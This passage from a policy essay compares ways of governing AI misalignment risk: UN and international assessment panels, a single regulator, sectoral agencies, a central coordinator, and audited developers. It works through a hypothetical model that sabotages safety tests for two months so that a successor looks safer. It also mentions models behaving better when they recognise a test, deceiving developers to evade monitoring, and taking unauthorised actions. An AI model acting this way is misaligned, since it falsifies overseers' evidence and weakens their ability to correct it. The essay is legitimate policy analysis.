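Most of the evidence on misalignment is inside a few AI companies. Climate scientists can get most of their evidence without asking oil companies, because rival governments run their own weather stations and satellites and share the readings. According to the UN panel, some disclosures by AI developers are now mandatory, but government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. An assessor without access to company records can miss a danger entirely. The panel could not have known about the June Medicare access when it published its preliminary report in July, because OpenAI did not discover the access until August.

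AI also changes too fast for a seven-year cycle. The Safety Report found in February that the behaviour needed for a loss of control had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. By September, Bengio described the attack on Hugging Face as a case where the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The UN panel's short briefs are a sensible response. They are possible partly because governments do not approve the text, but for the same reason no government has committed itself to what they contain.

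Speed and political commitment are hard to combine in an international scientific panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance. One possible compromise is for governments to approve a short annual summary while the scientists remain free to publish urgent briefs on their own.

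The hardest difference to overcome may be that loss of control, unlike climate change, has no agreed measure. The average temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, a figure the Global Challenges Foundation takes from the World Meteorological Organization. Governments can compare that figure with the goal they set in Paris. AI researchers often measure progress by the length of the software tasks that agents can complete, which the UN panel reports has been doubling every four to seven months. But this measures ability, and a very able agent might still do exactly what people want.

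A better measure might be how often agents take serious actions that nobody authorised. Britain's AI Security Institute counted such actions in its July hacking exercise, but an easier exercise or a stricter sandbox would have produced a different total. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that climate scientists don't have when they measure melting ice.

AI assessors could still propose clear triggers for a response, as asteroid experts have done, even if they don't agree on how likely a loss of control is.

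### Whether an agreed assessment leads to action

Governments find it harder to disown a risk once there is an agreed assessment of it, partly because officials plan from lists. The UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, have drawn up a list of 302 hazards to guide governments. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of experts to identify ten of these that could lead to a global catastrophe. AI was not among the 302, so the paper added it separately, along with climate change, as a process that could create or worsen other hazards.

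Stauffer and colleagues conclude that existing institutions suit events of known frequency and manageable severity but are unfit for the worst cases. They also note that governments share ownership of the hazards most likely to escalate. In their own 2019 mapping, Rhodes and Kemp called the development of AI that could match people at most tasks "ungoverned". The UN's telecommunications agency and the international standards body had some relevance to AI but no direct mandate over it. No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. For AI, the new assessors have begun to fill the gap in foresight but not the gap in coordination.

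A global panel can also answer the suspicion that only a few people in rich countries are preoccupied with loss of control. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the same two organisations, found that American and British authors had written about 65% of the recent academic literature, and that no institution in Asia or Africa was explicitly devoted to the subject. The UN panel has members from every region, and according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the main value of its July report was how quickly experts from different countries agreed. Officials in Nairobi or Jakarta may find such agreement more persuasive than a warning from a Californian company.

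The opposing argument is that governments can commission reports to look busy. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, citing the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". His administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The academy largely agreed with the IPCC that June, but Bush did not change his mind about the treaty. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

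Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required governments to review its limits at least every four years in light of the latest science, so each scientific assessment arrived when they had a decision to make. They tightened the limits repeatedly.

The UN panel's reports have no such deadline. They go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026, where governments discuss AI but do not have to decide anything. The worry that reports will substitute for government action is therefore reasonable, but it applies best to a government that would otherwise have acted. If no agency was going to work on misalignment, a report does little harm and might persuade a legislature to assign the job. The danger is greater in a country like Australia, which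 has already promised a regulator and could use the next international report as a reason to wait.

### How the assessors score as owners

| Element | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Partial: assesses loss of control but does not manage it | Partial: the same, for civilian AI only | Partial: improves tests of advanced AI |
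| Powers | No | No | No |
| Information | No: relies mostly on published research | No: cannot demand company records | Partial: some members see unreleased models, by agreement |
| Capacity | Partial: over 100 experts, but only to write reports | Partial: 40 experts and a small secretariat that depends on donors | Partial: strong in Britain, much weaker elsewhere |
| Accountability | No | No | No |

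The low scores for powers reflect a deliberate choice. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and many governments would have refused to create a panel with regulatory powers.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

On November 23, 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to go beyond assessment. He asked them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. That openness would give the scientific panel some of the evidence it lacks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)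 reports that he suggested starting with an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common standards for the most advanced AI. He added that AI companies should be held to account as the makers of aircraft and nuclear technology are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had already argued in September that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not work (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

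The published accounts of his proposal do not specify who would do the overseeing. Inspectors with a right to enter laboratories would add a great deal to what the panel does now, whereas a committee that reads companies' own reports would add little. But governments would have to grant inspectors that right, and the United States voted against even the panel. The closest precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, opened in 1957, almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, even with strong American support. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the deadline.

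## One accountable owner or many sectoral ones

If governments agree on the framework Guterres wants, each will still have to decide which of its own bodies enforces it. A government could give the job to a single regulator, or leave it to the agencies that already oversee banks, hospitals and other sectors. It could also ask someone at the centre of government to coordinate those agencies, or make AI developers responsible for the risk and have outsiders check their work.

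The choice matters most for cases that almost no agency handles well now. Suppose a developer uses one of its models internally to run safety tests on newer ones. An engineer discovers that the model has been sabotaging the tests for two months, so that one of the newer models looks safer than it is. Neither model is on sale, and nobody has been hurt.

### A single regulator

*Defense in Depth*, a 2024 report by the American company Gladstone AI, called for a new federal agency that would license the training of the most powerful models and write the safety rules. The State Department paid for the report but did not endorse it. Gladstone was worried that people would use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers would lose control of it.

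The EU's AI Office is already close to being a regulator of this kind, and Australia has promised one. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it would enforce standards on every company that makes the most advanced models and wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use. According to Information Age, the regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks by the AI Safety Institute. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will coordinate the design of the standards. Dividing coordination, testing and enforcement among three bodies is reasonable, but the legislation will need to make clear which of them is accountable if a dangerous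 model passes the checks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before the US Congress at the beginning of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of them. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Most of this would take 18 months to come into effect, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

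Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on private organisations for testing. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the under secretary who licenses those organisations would also receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

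Supporters of a single regulator mostly argue that companies should no longer be left to regulate themselves. In September, a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that the government should set the standards and that audits should be mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, likewise says "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

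### Sectoral agencies using existing law

The best-developed case for relying on existing agencies comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, which it published with Governing for Impact in 2024, lists powers that agencies could use under existing statutes. The Labor Department, for example, could apply workplace safety law to software that monitors and manages employees. The think tank presented these as steps agencies could take while Congress worked on new laws, so it was not arguing against having a regulator later.

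Sectoral agencies know the places where people use AI. A medical regulator understands what happens on a ward when a machine gives the wrong dose, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this.

Australia took a broadly sectoral approach before the Medicare case. The Australian Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe* makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for its harms, and promises to update "targeted laws" as problems appear. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, lists five of the safety priorities that ministers announced, including privacy, safety at work and pricing based on surveillance. None of the five covers a model that misbehaves inside the company that made it, and the government announced its regulator after an incident that did not fit the list.

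### A central coordinator

A coordinator leaves powers with the agencies and tries to make sure they use them. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes giving this role to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews new regulations.

At present the office mainly reacts to agencies' proposals, checking whether the benefits of a proposed rule justify its costs. If an agency does nothing about a catastrophic risk, the office has no proposal to review. The courts don't help much either, since they regularly strike down rules but hardly ever order an agency to write one. Livermore would have the president order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with public comments and an interagency group. The review would look for measures worth their cost and recommend new laws where no agency had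 the necessary authority.

Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, and one helped get trans fats listed on food labels. But the Food and Drug Administration already had the power to require those labels. Livermore himself points out that it is hard to identify even a default agency for advanced AI, so the office might have no agency to write to. He also describes the office as badly overstretched.

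The Trump administration has a different kind of coordinator. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Intelligence agencies are good at keeping secrets and moving quickly, but their main work is finding out what foreign powers are doing, so misalignment is as far from their core task as from most other agencies'.

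### Developers under outside audit

Developers could also own the risk themselves, with outsiders checking how well they manage it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and leading companies signed in September 2026, moves in this direction. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

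Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, thinks a law with fixed rules would soon be outdated. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for what happens in the real world. Competition could help verifiers keep up with the technology, but it could also encourage them to please the companies that hire them, as credit rating agencies did before 2008 when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new audit industry.

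A further difficulty is that executives can dismiss members of their internal safety teams, which gives them a good deal of influence over what those teams report. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and Hashim and Irwin quote one of them as saying that the company did so because they put safety ahead of its near-term interests, though this is one side of a dispute.

The proposals differ in how directly they deal with misalignment:

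| Proposal | Arrangement | Is misalignment named? |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's agency | Single regulator | In substance: loss of control is one of its two main concerns |
| Australia's regulator | Single regulator | Yes: companies would have to report "misaligned behavior" |
| SAFE AI Act | Single regulator | In substance: models' unintended actions and human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Single regulator, private testers | Not in Hashim and colleagues' account |
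| FRONTIER Act | Single regulator, private testers | In part: loss of control and, since November, AI that improves itself |
| Center for American Progress | Sectoral agencies | No: mostly harm to workers, borrowers and the like |
| Catastrophic Risk Review | Central coordinator | In substance: a superintelligence "indifferent to human well-being" |
| White House Accord | Audited developers | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |

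### What happened in consumer finance and atomic energy

Before 2011, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting Americans from bad loans, and nearly all of them had other work they considered more important. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994, but it focused on interest rates and the soundness of banks and did not use the power broadly until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Some lenders could choose their regulator. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched to a more lenient one in 2007.

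Congress responded by moving most of these duties to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. By early 2025 the bureau had won about $21 billion for consumers in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. It still missed some abuses. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2013 that Wells Fargo staff were opening accounts customers had not asked for, and the bureau did not fine the bank until 2016.

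In February 2025, the bureau's new acting head, Russell Vought, told employees to stop nearly all work. Two months later the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the remaining 1,700. Lawsuits delayed the dismissals, but a change of president had already done more damage to consumer protection in a few weeks than it could easily have done when seven agencies shared the job. State officials could still enforce much of the law, because Congress had deliberately left them that power. All three AI bills similarly leave stronger state laws in place. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the original version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reports.

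The Atomic Energy Commission had a different weakness. From 1954 the law required it both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. At public hearings on emergency reactor cooling systems, engineers from the government's own laboratories expressed doubts that the commission had played down. In 1974 Congress split the commission into a safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an agency for energy research.

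After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that, even after the split, the regulator had kept some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power. More recently, the complaint has been that the regulator is too cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that it would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator has reason to be slow when it is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for the electricity that reactors produce.

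This history weighs against giving the authority to the Commerce Department, as all three American bills would. The department exists to help American business. It employs the government's best testers of AI models, and in June 2026 it showed that it could get a model withdrawn within hours. But a Commerce Secretary who wants American companies to sell AI around the world would also decide whether to block their newest products. Gladstone's proposed separate agency would avoid this conflict of interest, though Congress would have to create it from scratch.

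### The case for concentration and the case against

A single owner makes it easier to act on misalignment while it is still confined to the laboratory, which sectoral agencies can rarely do. Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, has argued in a speech that governments should deal with models that cheat and deceive at that stage.

A single agency also makes better use of scarce experts. If ten agencies each needed 20 people who could judge whether a model was hiding something, they would have to find 200, about twice the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Even one agency may struggle to hire enough of them. When Australia announced its regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" An early draft of FRONTIER would have given Commerce's AI centre $100 million a year and let it pay experts above the normal government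 scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

Advocates of a single owner most often cite clear blame as the advantage, but this depends on the public knowing what the owner was supposed to do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's review of new models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind the review, so outsiders could not even tell which models it covered, and Congress could not easily blame officials for breaking rules it had not seen.

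A regulator that deals with about five companies is also easier to capture than one that deals with five thousand. Its staff would come from those companies and might hope to return to them. The companies can also influence the law before the regulator exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Sectoral agencies can be captured too, as Countrywide's choice of regulator suggests, but an AI developer would have to win over many of them.

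Several agencies checking for the same problem can be safer than one. Suppose a single agency would fail 30% of the time to catch a model that sabotages tests. Two agencies checking independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if each relaxed because the other was also checking, and so missed it 60% of the time, both would miss it 36% of the time, which is worse than having one agency. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts the second outcome. The agencies' checks would not be independent, either, if both relied on the same falsified results from the same company.

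Appointing one owner can make everyone else less vigilant. With an AI regulator in place, a hospital inspector may stop asking what an AI agent can do on the hospital's network, assuming somebody else has checked. Agencies may also fight over the job before an owner is appointed. In July a bipartisan bill proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Another bill would have the Energy Department evaluate loss of control, the three main proposals favour Commerce, and an intelligence chief runs the president's task force.

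The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi doubt that governments can solve this problem by merging agencies. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they show that Congress very often gives several agencies overlapping duties, and that merging them tends to move the overlaps elsewhere. They prefer tools that make agencies work together, such as a legal duty to consult, signed agreements about who does what, and joint rules. In 2010, for example, the environment and transport agencies wrote a single set of standards for the fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions of new cars, so manufacturers did not have to follow two separate sets.

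Their argument is persuasive about AI in banks and hospitals. It helps much less with training and internal deployment, because agencies can only coordinate powers they already have. Both agencies in the car example had power over cars, but no agency has power over training or internal deployment.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt about concentrating on the model. They accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they call society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. When an agent deleted PocketOS's data, the hosting company was able to restore it without anyone needing to know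 why the agent had deleted it.

Relying on resilience favours sectoral agencies, since they are the ones who can make banks and power companies prepare backups. Backups are also a useful hedge, because they would still work if the regulator missed something or a president closed the regulator. Resilience helps less against a model that is steadily corrupting the research meant to make its successors safe, because there may be no visible damage to recover from until much later.

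The two sides are partly talking about different stages, since most of the advantages of sectoral agencies appear once people are using a model, while those of a single owner mostly appear earlier. A government could reasonably make one body responsible for what happens inside developers and leave the use of models to the agencies that know each sector. Congress did something similar in 2010, when it gave the new bureau consumer protection but left the soundness of banks to the bank regulators. The central body and the sectoral agencies would need a duty to tell each other what they find, and Freeman and Rossi's tools would help with that.

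### Who would handle the sabotaged tests

The developer's engineer has just found out what its model has been doing. What happens next depends on which arrangement is in place:

| Arrangement | Who is told | Who may act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | The regulator, if the duty to report covers misalignment | The regulator, which can block a release and perhaps internal use | The head of the regulator, to the legislature |
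| Sectoral agencies | Possibly a state office, otherwise nobody | Each agency, once a model reaches its sector | Nobody, for the sabotage itself |
| Central coordinator | The coordinator, if the company or an agency passes the news on | Whichever agencies have relevant powers | The coordinator, but only for the coordination |
| Audited developer | The internal safety team, then the auditor | The company | Executives, to their board, and the auditor for its own report |

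Under every arrangement the company acts first, because only its engineers can switch the model off that afternoon. The arrangements differ in who then decides which of the last two months' test results are worthless, and whether to delay the newer model while the company repeats those tests. A company deciding alone might do this very well, but it might also be three weeks from a launch with a rival close behind, which would give it a reason to avoid a delay.

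An auditor that learned about the sabotage could insist on new tests. But the model had been falsifying the results that auditors read, so an auditor who visited a month earlier could have approved them in good faith. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies. They would run their own tests, so they would have had a better chance of noticing that the company's results differed from theirs.

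With only sectoral agencies in place, a report would most likely go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws on AI incidents cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The federal draft that became FRONTIER left such cases out. If the newer model were later sold inside a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration could examine the device but would have no particular reason to doubt the developer's tests.

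A coordinator who heard the news could call a meeting the same day. If the agencies at the meeting had no power over internal deployment, she could ask the company to delay the launch, and it could refuse.

Australia's regulator might never hear of the case. ABC News reports that companies would have to notify the government of misaligned behaviour, but Information Age mentions only cybersecurity incidents. That narrower duty might not cover a model that sabotages tests on its own developer's computers, because the model has not hacked anything. Even with the wider duty, Australia could keep the newer model out of its own market but could not make a Californian company stop using the old one. Under the SAFE AI Act, an American regulator could make the company stop, and could also ask other developers whether they train their models in the same way. Nobody in the other three arrangements has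 the job of asking them.
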